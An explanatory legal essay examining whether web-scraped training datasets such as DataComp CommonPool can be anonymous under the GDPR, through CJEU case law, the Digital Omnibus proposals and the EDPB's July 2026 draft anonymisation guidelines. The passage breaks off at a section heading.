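# Whether web-scraped datasets can count as anonymised: the legal test of identifiability applied to images and resumes

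## How scraped datasets are made and what "anonymised" means in law

A web-scraped dataset is a collection of text, pictures or both that software has copied from the open web. Developers use these datasets mainly to train machine-learning models. The larger ones hold billions of items, so no one has looked at more than a small fraction of their contents. Because much of the web is about people, the datasets contain faces, names, home addresses and family photographs. The people who compile a dataset therefore often run cleaning software before releasing it, to blur faces, remove pornography or delete strings of digits that look like telephone numbers.

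People then tend to call the result anonymised. In everyday speech, this means roughly that someone took the names out. The word has a narrower meaning in European Union law, and the Union's main data protection statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not apply to anonymous data. Whether a dataset qualifies depends on identifiability, meaning whether someone could still tell a person in it apart from everybody else, and the cleaning matters only insofar as it affects this.

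### From web archive to link table

DataComp CommonPool is a good example because its compilers documented nearly every step. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) presents this pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs as the raw material for a contest in dataset design. Every contestant trains the same kind of model, one that learns to match pictures with descriptions, using the same code and computing budget. Because contestants compete only on their choice of training data, the pool had to be big and fairly raw.

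The material came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web and publishes new files about once a month. The curators took everything available from 2014 to November 2022. From each archived page they extracted the address of every image and its alternative text, the short description that a web page attaches to a picture for accessibility. That text serves as the image's caption. Removing exact duplicates left about 88 billion pairs of address and caption. At this stage the software compared only addresses and captions, so the same photograph at two addresses counted as two entries.

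Between December 2022 and March 2023, the curators tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained about 16.8 billion. Filters for explicit content then removed around 19% of the pairs, which left 13.6 billion. Another program found near-copies of the contest's test images, and removing them left 13.1 billion. The curators then randomly selected the final 12.8 billion from these.

The curators published a table of links rather than the images themselves. Each row holds an image's address, its caption and metadata: the original dimensions, a numerical summary of the content, the coordinates of any detected faces, and a hash (a fingerprint of the file, used to check that the image is still the same). To obtain the images, a user runs a script that visits each address. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, an audit of CommonPool, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out that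 every user therefore has to scrape the web again. They also report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, including smaller subsets, from the sharing platform Hugging Face. The curators meant the pool for research, but its licence permits commercial use. Many different parties may therefore hold this material, with very different resources for identifying the people in it.

### What each cleaning step removes

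The explicit-content filter screens captions and images separately. For captions, the curators used Detoxify, a language model that scores text for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and similar qualities, and discarded any pair whose caption scored above 0.1 in any category. In spot checks, they found that it handled multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo poorly. For images, they trained a classifier that reached 97.4% accuracy on a held-out test set. Neither tool checks whether people can be identified, so a holiday snapshot captioned with a family's full names passes both, as does an ordinary resume.

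Removing near-copies of test images stops a model from scoring well on pictures it was trained on, and has no privacy purpose either.

Face blurring is the only step the curators took specifically for privacy. A detection program draws a box around each face it finds and stores the coordinates in the link table. The download script later blurs the contents of each box on the user's own machine. Blurring is on by default, but Hong and colleagues note that a user can easily switch it off. They add that any user can also use the coordinates to locate the faces they are meant to hide.

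Some compilers search text for personal data that has a recognisable format. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, recommends filters of this kind for telephone and social security numbers in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Such filters work poorly for names, which have no fixed format, and worse for phrases like "the only vet on the island". CommonPool's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and contents, lists the image filter, the caption filter and the face blurring as the three measures against exposing sensitive material. None of them searches for names, numbers or documents, and Hong and colleagues later found resumes, passport numbers and credit card numbers during their audit of the dataset.

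In the datasheet, Gadre and colleagues wrote that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Asked whether the dataset could be used to identify anyone, they answered that "even with our face blurring procedure, it may still be possible". They explained that the detector can fail, that athletes and celebrities may wear distinctive clothes, and that captions probably contain names, though not always the name of the person in the picture. Anyone who calls the pool anonymised because it was cleaned is therefore claiming more than its curators did.

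### Personal, identifiable, anonymous, pseudonymised

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". "Any information" sets no threshold of secrecy or importance, so a caption or a picture can count. A "natural person" is a human being rather than a company, and Recital 27 excludes the dead. The regulators' draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (EDPB, 2026) treats a picture of a person as a clear case of information "relating to" that person, because its content is about them.

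Under Article 4(1), a person is identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly. The article lists names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers, as well as features of a person's physical, physiological, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. A name is therefore only one of many ways to identify someone. The EDPB interprets identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A stranger who can pick out one woman from every other woman in a town has identified her in this sense, even without learning her name.

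Recital 26 describes how easy identification must be for a person to count as identifiable. Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation. Under the Official Journal text, hosted by the Polish data protection authority UODO, an assessor has to consider every method that is "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, and singling someone out is one such method. It may be open to the controller (the person or body that decides why and how to process the data) or to "another person". What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors such as the cost of identification, the time it takes, the technology available when the processing happens, and technological developments.

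A merely theoretical chance of identification does not make data personal. But a compiler cannot establish that data is anonymous just by showing that its own staff would be unable to name anybody, since other people's means of identification can count too. The European court rulings on who must be able to identify a person address whose means count and how far. Because the test refers to technology, the answer can also change over time, and a picture that nobody could realistically trace when a compiler released it may become traceable later.

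The same recital defines anonymous information as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. This includes information that never concerned such a person, like a photograph of a glacier, and personal data "rendered anonymous" so that the person "is not or no longer identifiable". The recital specifies this result but not a procedure for reaching it, so no set list of filters guarantees that a dataset counts as anonymous.

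Pseudonymised data fall short of that result. Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. For example, a compiler pseudonymises a set of captions by replacing every name with a random code and locking away the list that matches codes to names. Recital 26 treats such data as information about an identifiable person where additional information could restore the link, which is clearly the case for the compiler, who holds the list. Under the relative approach, the same captions may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to obtain it.

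CommonPool's blurred faces hardly fit even this lesser category, because the additional information is not kept separate. The row that the script uses to make a blurred image also contains the URL of the unblurred original.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to Article 4(1) as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*, information would have ceased to be personal data for an entity if the law prohibited identification or if identification took disproportionate effort. A compromise text among the member states, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The regulators' drafts of July 2026 are based on the 2016 wording.

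### What depends on the label

Under the GDPR, anyone who holds personal data needs a lawful basis for using them, must tell people about the use (with exceptions), may collect no more than the purpose requires, and must handle requests for access or deletion. "Processing" in Article 4(2) includes collecting, storing, altering, publishing and erasing data, so a scraper is processing personal data, and has these duties, from the first download. None of these duties apply to anonymous data, including anonymous data used for research and statistics (Recital 26).

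Anyone who can reverse the pseudonymisation of data still has data protection obligations for them. According to Recital 28, pseudonymisation can reduce risks and help controllers meet their obligations, which implies that those obligations still apply.

Anonymising personal data does not remove the need for a lawful basis for collecting it. The EDPB stresses that anonymising personal data is itself processing and needs a lawful basis too. It adds that a controller who shares an anonymous version, while the data remain personal in its own hands, is still bound by the GDPR for its own copy. CommonPool's curators downloaded billions of images before any blurring took place. Even if the released table had been perfectly anonymous, the download would still have needed a lawful basis wherever the GDPR applied to it. Under Article 3, the GDPR covers controllers and processors established in the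 Union, and those elsewhere who offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there.

Wrongly labelling data as anonymous can itself cause problems, because controllers owe people clear information about what happens to their data. In its draft, the EDPB tells controllers not to use words like "anonymous" or "de-identified" while individuals are still identifiable.

### Public, filtered, anonymous, lawful

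People arguing about scraped data often confuse four independent claims: that the data were public, that somebody filtered them, that they are anonymous, and that the use is lawful. The table below uses the example of an invented baker in Ghent, Ilse Varholm, who uses a timer to photograph herself behind her counter and captions the picture "Ilse Varholm in her bakery". In each row, exactly one of the four claims is true.

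| What happens | Public | Filtered | Anonymous | Lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse posts the picture on her open website. A company copies it into a training set unaltered and has no lawful basis for doing so. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The picture sits in Ilse's private album. A thief sells it to the company, which blurs her face and leaves the caption alone. | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ilse steps out of the frame, so the private picture shows only bread, and she captions it "Rye loaves". The company takes it in breach of her copyright and runs no filter. | No | No | Yes | No |
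| Ilse sends the original picture to the company from her private album and, after a clear explanation, freely agrees to its use in training. The company runs no filter and meets its other duties. | No | No | No | Yes |

Probably the most common mistake is to assume that data is lawful to use because it is public. Hong and colleagues observe that the GDPR does not exempt personal data merely because they are publicly accessible. The EDPB adds that putting data on an open web page does not amount to consent to scraping, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file (which lists what crawlers should leave alone). The person in a picture may also not be the one who posted it. CommonPool's curators concede that their pool may include private material that others put online out of malice or ignorance. United States privacy statutes use other terms, such as "de-identified" for data that nobody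 can reasonably link to a person. Many of them, including California's and Oregon's, also exclude "publicly available" information under certain conditions.

The second row has been filtered but is not anonymous. Blurring hid the face, but five words of caption underneath name the person.

Anonymity resolves only the data protection question. The photograph of bread in the third row doesn't relate to an identifiable person, but Ilse owns it and can still object to the copying.

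Data does not have to be anonymous to be used lawfully. Consent is rarely practical for a scraper that has no contact with the people in the data, so private companies that train generative models usually rely on what the GDPR calls legitimate interest. Under the EDPB's test, the company must meet three conditions: the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh it. Filtering can help meet the third condition even when people remain identifiable.

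## European court rulings on who must be able to identify a person

Recital 26 of the GDPR counts the means of identification that the controller or "another person" is reasonably likely to use, but it doesn't specify who that other person can be. The broadest reading would make data personal for everyone as soon as anyone could link them to a person, while the narrowest would require each holder to consider only its own abilities. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, developed a position between these two over five cases from 2016 to 2025. None of the cases concerned scraped data, so applying them to a dataset like CommonPool isn't straightforward.

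### Breyer: a name that only the internet provider knew

Patrick Breyer wanted the German courts to stop the government from keeping his IP address, the number that lets a computer receive data over the internet, after each of his visits to several federal institutions' websites. Most of these sites kept logs to fend off attacks and help prosecute attackers. Each entry recorded the page, any search terms, the time, the amount of data and the visitor's IP address.

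The IP address was dynamic, meaning it changed with every new connection. The federal institutions could not look up whose it was, but Breyer's internet provider could. A German appeal court therefore held that the address was personal data for the website only if Breyer had revealed his identity during the visit, for instance through an email address containing his name. Otherwise, only the internet provider could connect it to him.

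When the case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the judges noted that legal scholars disagreed about who must be able to identify the person. Under an "objective" criterion, data is personal if some third party can identify the person. Under a "relative" criterion, the same IP address can be personal data for the internet provider but not for a website that would need disproportionate effort to get the name. The judges asked the CJEU whether the provider's knowledge made the address personal data for the website too.

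In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU considered who must be able to identify a person under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with a very similar definition of personal data and a very similar recital. The directive covered people who can be identified "indirectly", so a piece of information did not have to identify anyone on its own. It also referred to means used by "any other person", and the court inferred that no single party had to hold all the information needed. But combining the information had to be a means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The court said this test is not met if the law prohibits identification, or if identification would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant".

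German law did not let the internet provider give the name directly to the website. But after a cyberattack, the website could contact the competent authority, which could obtain the name from the provider and start a prosecution. The address was therefore personal data for the website, provided that the German court confirmed this route existed.

The CJEU thus looked at what this particular website could do, which sounds like the relative criterion, but it interpreted the available means of identification broadly. It was enough that the website could go through the authorities, even though it could do so only in special circumstances and nobody had identified Breyer that way. A ban on the most direct means made no difference as long as another lawful one remained.

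In the same judgment, the CJEU held that German law could not prohibit storing the addresses to keep the websites running unless it allowed that aim to be weighed against the visitors' rights. Storing the addresses could therefore be lawful even though they were personal data.

### Scania and IAB Europe: supplying data to people who know more

The CJEU's *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023) is usually called *Scania*, after the lorry manufacturer in the dispute. EU law obliges vehicle manufacturers to give independent repairers and parts dealers access to technical information. Scania let them search its website by the last seven figures of a vehicle identification number, but did not give them the numbers themselves. A German association of parts wholesalers sued. The Regional Court in Cologne asked the CJEU, among other things, whether EU vehicle law gave manufacturers a lawful basis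 under the GDPR for disclosing the numbers. The Cologne court doubted that the numbers were personal data.

The CJEU agreed that a vehicle identification number is not personal data as such, but noted that a vehicle's registration certificate shows it together with the holder's name and address. If the holder is a human being rather than a company, the number is personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to link it to them. The CJEU left the Cologne court to determine whether the independent dealers had such means. If they did, the numbers would be personal data for the dealers and, "indirectly, for the vehicle manufacturers making it available", even if they were not in themselves personal data for the manufacturers. Supplying the numbers would then be processing under the GDPR, but it would be lawful because the vehicle legislation required it.

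*Breyer* was about a holder that could get the information needed to identify a person from someone else. Under *Scania*, a supplier's data can become personal because of what its recipients know, even if the supplier cannot get that information itself.

Four months later, in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU dealt with an organisation that said it could not see the data. IAB Europe sets standards for the online advertising industry. One of these standards uses a string of characters to record which data uses an internet user has accepted or refused. Advertising platforms and data brokers receive the string to learn the user's choices. According to SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data*, the system also places a cookie on the user's device, and the string and cookie together can lead to the user's IP address. In 2022,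 the Belgian data protection authority decided that the string was personal data and that IAB Europe was a controller, and fined it.

IAB Europe appealed, and a Brussels court referred the case to the CJEU. Without outside help, IAB Europe could neither access its members' data nor combine the string with anything else. The CJEU held that the string was still personal data if it could be linked by reasonable means to an identifier such as an IP address.

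Osborne Clarke's *Technology, Media and Telecommunications (TMT)* explains that IAB Europe's own rules obliged its members to give it the information it would need to identify users. Much like the German websites, the association therefore had a realistic way of getting the information it lacked. The CJEU did not hold that a string of characters is personal data for anyone who sees it.

The CJEU also held that an organisation can be a joint controller without direct access to the data, if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps determine why and how it happens. The organisation is not automatically responsible for what others do with the data afterwards. This reasoning may matter for compilers who publish links and a script for users to download the data themselves.

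### OC v Commission: a press release that journalists could decode

On 5 May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, announced that it had uncovered a fraud involving a Greek scientist. It did not name her, but it disclosed that she was young and female, that her father worked at the Greek university in question, and that she led a network of more than 40 researchers. It also disclosed that the grant was around €1.1 million and which EU agency had paid it. A German journalist identified her and named her on Twitter. She sued the European Commission for damages, and the court papers refer to her as OC.

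The General Court, which hears such claims before they can go to the CJEU on appeal, dismissed hers in 2022. It held that an average reader had to be able to identify her from the press release itself. It did not treat the journalist as an average reader because he specialised in science and already knew about her.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024) overturned this, on the same day as *IAB Europe*. The court reasoned that identifying somebody indirectly always requires additional information from elsewhere, and that the legislation sets no conditions on who adds it. The case concerned Regulation 2018/1725, which applies to EU institutions, but the court interprets its definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's. The court also noted that press releases are meant for journalists, so the General Court could not treat a journalist as an untypical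 reader.

The court then considered how much effort identification would take. People in OC's field who knew her career could recognise her from the combination of details. Strangers would have to do some research. The funding agency's website described about 70 projects at Greek institutions, with details such as the project manager's name, the host institution or the size of the grant. Reading through these and running a few web searches was not disproportionate, particularly because an accusation of fraud makes readers want to know who was accused. The risk of identification was therefore not insignificant, and the press release contained personal data.

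OC did not need to prove that any reader had identified her, since the law requires only that a person be identifiable. The court also made clear that the journalist's success in identifying her did not by itself prove that she was identifiable.

*General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* (Wahl, 2025) reports that, after the case went back to the General Court, the court ordered the Commission on 1 October 2025 to pay OC €50,000. The court found that the public had not needed to know her age, gender, nationality or her father's employment, but it accepted the mention of the grant amount. The award also covered breaches of the presumption of innocence and of OLAF's duty to be impartial, so it doesn't show how much was for the data protection breach alone. Greek courts had meanwhile cleared her of all of OLAF's accusations.

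### EDPS v SRB: coded comments for an auditor

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, writing down or converting the investments of shareholders and some creditors. It then asked the auditing firm Deloitte to assess whether these shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. It invited them to comment before it made a final decision on compensation.

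They first had to register with proof of their identity and investment. In November 2018, those who qualified received a personal link to a form with seven questions. In all, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, and software gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB staff who handled the comments could not see the registration data or the key that linked codes to people.

After removing duplicates and irrelevant comments, the SRB had 3,730 left. In June 2019 it put the 1,104 that concerned Deloitte's valuation on a secure server, where a limited number of Deloitte staff could read them. Deloitte received the codes but not the key. The SRB used the codes so that it could later prove it had considered every comment.

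Participants then filed five complaints with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees EU institutions. A controller must tell people who will receive their data, and the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The SRB argued that what it had sent to Deloitte was not personal data. The EDPS disagreed. In November 2020 it found that the SRB had broken the rule, but it took no corrective measures because of the SRB's safeguards.

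The General Court annulled that decision in April 2023. According to *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (Chiara, 2025), the court faulted the EDPS for assuming that the comments related to their authors without examining the comments' content, purpose or effect. It also held that the EDPS should have investigated whether Deloitte could identify the authors, instead of relying on the SRB's ability to do so.

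On appeal, the EDPS argued that coded data remain personal data for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The EDPB supported it and warned that a controller could otherwise take data outside the law just by handing them to a company that lacked the key. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) called the General Court's separation of the SRB's perspective from Deloitte's "wholly artificial and not objective", since both were processing the comments for the same purpose.

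#### The relative approach

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU rejected the claim that coded data are always personal data for everyone. The SRB had sent coded comments to Deloitte and kept the key. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, but they might not be for Deloitte if two conditions held. Deloitte had to be unable to undo the SRB's protective measures, and those measures had to prevent it in practice from attributing the comments to people in other ways, such as by cross-checking them against other information. A comment describing an unusual shareholding might reveal its author even if the key were secure.

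Under this relative approach, the same data may be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The court relied mainly on the wording of the law. Data are personal only if someone can identify the person, and under the recital, courts must assess this by considering cost, time and technology. If data were personal whenever a key existed, this assessment would be unnecessary. The court added that a company cannot fulfil some duties, such as informing people, if it has no way of finding out who they are.

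The court relied on *Scania* to answer the worry about a loophole. If Deloitte had passed the comments on to another company, and nobody could rule out that this company had reasonable means of matching them to the people who wrote them, the comments would have been personal data for both the transfer and the company's later use of them.

The CJEU explained when coded data could be anonymous for a recipient, but it did not decide whether the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. People sometimes cite the case as if it had found that they were.

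#### Why the General Court's ruling still fell

According to the CJEU's press release *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the court agreed with the General Court in rejecting the EDPS's blanket rule, but set aside the General Court's 2023 ruling for other reasons.

The CJEU held that the comments related to their authors because a person's opinions express that person's thinking. The EDPS therefore did not have to examine the comments' purpose and effect as well.

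The other reason was the duty to inform people when collecting their data. The law requires a controller to name potential recipients at that point, partly so that people can decide whether to provide the data. A shareholder looking at the SRB's form in November 2018 needed to know that Deloitte might read the answers. Whether Deloitte could work out in June 2019 who had written them was irrelevant to that choice. The CJEU therefore judged identifiability at the time of collection and from the controller's point of view. The SRB knew who had written the comments, so it should have mentioned Deloitte, whether or not the comments would be personal data in Deloitte's hands. The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court to decide the SRB's remaining argument, about its right to good administration.

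The EDPS won the appeal but lost its main legal argument, which Chiara calls a Pyrrhic victory. According to Inside Privacy, the ruling helps recipients but changes nothing for the original controller, who must still comply fully with the GDPR when disclosing the data. Chiara suggests that contractors processing data on a controller's behalf might have to assess identifiability from the controller's perspective, in which case only recipients acting for their own purposes would benefit from the relative approach.

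The duty to inform in *SRB* concerned data that people had provided themselves. Article 14 of the GDPR covers data taken from other sources, as a scraper does from web pages, and makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort. The point about timing should still apply, so blurring images later would not excuse a compiler from duties that arose when it downloaded the originals.

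### A dataset that anyone can download

The facts of *SRB* are a poor match for the public release of a scraped dataset. Companies that want to call such a dataset anonymous will still turn to the ruling, because it is the most recent and the most favourable to them.

| | Deloitte and the SRB's comments | A stranger and CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Who could get the data | A limited number of staff working on one valuation | Anybody with an internet connection |
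| Where the identifying information was | In a separate database that Deloitte could not access | Sometimes in the caption, and often on the web page the image came from |
| What happened before release | The SRB sorted the comments and merged duplicates | Filters removed explicit material, and the download script blurs detected faces by default |
| Who controlled further copies | The SRB ran the server | Nobody, once a user has downloaded the files |

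According to the CJEU in *SRB*, "another person" in the recital means only people who have, or may have, access to means of identification that are reasonably likely to be used. This limits the inquiry a great deal when the only recipient is an auditor with a login, but hardly at all when a compiler puts a file on a public platform, because the possible recipients then include the subject's colleagues, a former partner, journalists and data brokers. The compiler can't assess each recipient's ability to identify the subject, and has to assume that some of them know things it does not.

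*OC v Commission* is much closer to this situation, since OLAF also published to the whole world. As an invented example, a dataset row might contain a photograph with the face blurred, no name, and the caption "Our new conductor with her father, the organist, after the harvest concert in Lindvik, 2018". Members of the choir would recognise her immediately, just as OC's colleagues could recognise a young Greek scientist with a father at the same university. A stranger could look for choirs in Lindvik and check who was conducting in 2018, which is probably less work than going through about 70 research projects. If the row also contains the picture's address on the choir's website, the website may identify her directly.

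The comparison is imperfect because OLAF had accused OC of fraud, which the CJEU gave as a reason why strangers would try to identify OC. Few people have any reason to investigate the conductor of a village choir. But the court's finding about OC's colleagues did not depend on public curiosity, so people who know the conductor could still identify her. Software that searches for every caption in turn would also search for hers, whether or not anyone was curious about her.

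Under *Scania*, even if the compiler could not identify the conductor, the row would be personal data for the people who can and, indirectly, for the compiler who made it available to them. Supplying only a picture and a sentence would not distinguish the compiler from Scania, which would have supplied only vehicle identification numbers.

This does not make every row personal data, because the test of insignificant risk still applies. None of the five cases addressed how having some identifiable rows affects the status of a whole collection.

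A compiler might also try to exclude identification with a licence that forbids users to look for the people in the pictures. The CJEU does disregard means of identification that the law prohibits, but a licence is a promise by a user, and none of the five rulings treated such a promise as sufficient. In *SRB*, the court wanted measures that would prevent Deloitte from identifying the authors. When anybody can copy a file and pass it on, a promise is a much weaker obstacle to identification than never having had the key.

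### The developer who never looks

A developer who only trains a model on such a dataset has a better argument. The software converts the pictures into numbers and uses them to adjust the model. Nobody at the company will look at more than a tiny fraction of several billion images, or cares who is in them. The CJEU stressed in *SRB* that the concept of personal data "is not unlimited", and that some duties make no sense for an organisation that is in no position to identify anyone. If Deloitte could perhaps read 1,104 comments one by one without handling personal data, it seems odd that a company should be handling personal data when its staff look at almost none of the images.

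This argument wrongly treats choosing not to identify people as being unable to identify them. Under the conditions the CJEU set, Deloitte's staff could not have worked out who wrote the comments even after months of study, whereas the developer can identify a person by opening a file and reading the caption. In *Breyer*, the German government had not tried to find out Breyer's name, and the court asked only whether it had the legal means to do so. OC likewise did not have to show that anybody had identified her. In *IAB Europe*, the association could not look at its members' data on its own, which is a stronger position than choosing not to look.

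A company can process personal data without any employee seeing them, because the GDPR's definition of processing expressly includes automated operations.

The CJEU has so far used interest in a person only to show that identification was more likely, as it did with readers' interest in *OC*. A company with no interest in individuals is less likely to look for them, which could matter because the test covers only means "reasonably likely to be used". But the court's two stated reasons for disregarding a means of identification are legal prohibition and disproportionate effort, and neither covers an easy step that the holder does not want to take. A court could still give more weight to a developer's lack of interest, but it would be going beyond the existing rulings.

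To rely on *SRB*, a developer would have to be in a position similar to Deloitte's. Another organisation would have to collect the data and remove the captions, web addresses and anything else that leads back to a person, and even someone who tried would have to be unable to identify anyone from what remained. This may be feasible for some kinds of data. The organisation that did the scraping would still have its data protection obligations, and the developer could no longer rely on *SRB* if it gave the data to somebody who could identify the people in them.

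### The attempt to change the definition

The European Commission had supported the SRB in court. Its Digital Omnibus proposal, published eleven weeks after the judgment, would have written the relative approach into the GDPR. Under the proposed text, which Chiara quotes, information would not be personal data for everyone just because one party could identify the person. It would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use, and would not become so "merely because a potential subsequent recipient has means" of identification.

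The Commission presented this as a codification of the CJEU's case law. That fairly describes the first two statements, but the last one is hard to reconcile with *Scania*. Under *Scania*, data that a supplier can't link to anyone are indirectly personal for that supplier when it makes them available to people who can make the link. Under the proposed wording, the compiler of a public dataset could have argued that its downloaders' ability to identify people was irrelevant to its own obligations, because a downloader is only a "potential" recipient until the download happens. That argument would have failed wherever the compiler itself could identify someone, for example by reading a name in a caption.

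The argument for the change was mainly about proportionality. Chiara, who is broadly sympathetic to the relative approach, argues that the GDPR's rigid duties unnecessarily burden a company that really cannot identify anyone, and that data protection law must have limits. But he also reports criticism from scholars and civil society groups that the draft replaced careful assessment of context with something close to a yes-or-no test. Another proposed article would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations, which Chiara thinks might encroach on the powers of data protection authorities.

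Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, objected on more practical grounds in September 2026. He argued that much of the data used in online advertising would formally cease to be personal, and that hostile states and scammers could then exploit it further down the chain of data brokers. He also expected the legal uncertainty to favour large companies that can afford the lawyers. These predictions concern a text that never became law, but the point about brokers addresses the same problem as *Scania*, that a holder that can't identify anyone may sell the data to one that can.

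The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data, as their February draft did (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position also adds an amendment setting out standards for pseudonymisation. If this version became law, the five rulings would still determine who counts as "another person".

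Developers may gain more from a different part of the Council's text. In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb attacks a new Article 88bis as "digital expropriation". On noyb's reading, the article would generally give companies a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". White describes the same part more neutrally, as clarifying the lawful ground for using personal data in AI training and the need for safeguards. On either account, it would make scraped personal data easier to use without making them anonymous.

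The Council's position is not yet law. The European Parliament must agree on its own position before the two can negotiate a final text with the Commission. White reports that Parliament had not done so as of 22 October 2026.

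## The European regulators' draft test of July 2026

The five rulings establish roughly whose ability to identify people counts, but they give a compiler no procedure for checking a particular dataset. The EDPB offers one in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, adopted on 7 July 2026. Such guidelines do not bind courts, but they come from the authorities that enforce the GDPR, so the draft is good evidence of how those authorities would judge a claim that scraped data are anonymous.

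The draft may still change. The EDPB took comments from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Finalising can be slow. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interest, went out for comment in October 2024 and were finalised in November 2026. According to the law firm Sidley's commentary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), much of the text in such drafts usually survives consultation.

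### Two questions, and a point of view

An assessor first asks whether the information relates to a natural person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data are anonymous.

Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The value of a house relates to its owner by purpose when an official uses it to calculate the owner's taxes. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relate to the drivers by effect, because the firm could also use them to see who is taking a break. A picture of a person nearly always relates to that person by content, so arguments about scraped images are almost entirely about identifiability.

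To illustrate identifiability, the EDPB describes live camera footage of a street. Many people in view are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so the combination identifies that person in that setting. In a dataset of billions of pictures, many people in black suits will be walking dogs, so picking one out takes more detail, which captions and backgrounds often supply.

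The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, so the assessor also has to choose whose point of view to take. The EDPB's basic question is "for whom is the data intended to be anonymous?" If a company publishes the data, the assessor has to consider the ability of everyone who might download it to identify people, but only the company's own ability may matter if it keeps the data on a secure server that nobody else can ever reach.

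Under the draft guidelines, if a company can identify the people in its data, the data is also personal for any contractor it hires, even one that could not identify anyone. This would apply, for example, to an agency analysing a retailer's customer records. Chiara had suggested that the law might treat contractors this way after *SRB*. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) calls the rule "striking", because *SRB* itself involved sharing data with a contractor, although the court could not take that into account. By contrast, a research institute that receives patient records from a hospital and decides independently what to do with them is judged by its own ability to identify the patients. For scraped data, the contractor rule means that a company can't keep the original pictures, hire a firm to train a model on a cleaned copy, and treat that copy as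 anonymous in the firm's hands.

### What people could realistically do

The assessor then considers which means of identification these people are reasonably likely to use. As in *Breyer*, means with an insignificant chance of success do not count.

The EDPB's objective factors include how unique, precise and accurate the records are, whether they have been aggregated, and the conditions of their release, especially any effective and permanent limits on access. The assessor must also consider technology, including reasonably foreseeable developments, as well as what additional information would identify people, how likely anyone is to get it, and how much time and money that would take. If the law provides a way to get the additional information, as it did in *Breyer*, the regulators treat its use as reasonably likely without further argument.

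"Means" covers everything from reading a document or searching the web to complex statistical inference, and it includes means that people can obtain from others. For example, a business partner that cannot re-identify customers itself might easily hire somebody who can. Depending on the circumstances, the assessor may have to consider rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals.

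#### Illegality, contracts and lack of interest

A compiler may accept that identification is possible but argue that nobody would do it, for example because it would be illegal. The EDPB agrees that people generally follow the law, so a legal ban normally removes a method from consideration. But evidence can rebut that assumption, for example if nobody enforces the ban, if people stand to gain from breaking it, or if people have broken it before in comparable situations.

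In the draft's example, a media company wants to give a local authority data that nobody can decode without the company's files. The authority obeys the law and will not break into those files, so the data are anonymous for the authority. But the company's network security is becoming outdated, and outsiders have already broken into its systems and those of similar companies. Anyone who intercepted the shared data could probably steal the files too, so the data would not be anonymous for that person. The company decides to upgrade its security and repeat the test.

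A contractual ban on identifying people does not count as a ban by law. The EDPB allows contracts to supplement technical measures if they are reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but warns that the parties can revise or disregard a contract. Such a clause in a public dataset's licence would therefore probably do very little to help its compiler pass the test.

The regulators also caution against relying on "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify somebody by accident or because an outside party forces them to. The value of re-identified data to the person doing it matters only insofar as it offsets the cost and effort. The court rulings left a little room for developers who never look at the training pictures to argue that they have no interest in identifying anyone, and the draft would leave less. Low value might still explain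 why nobody would spend months identifying someone, but it is a poor argument when identification takes a minute.

#### Cheaper detective work

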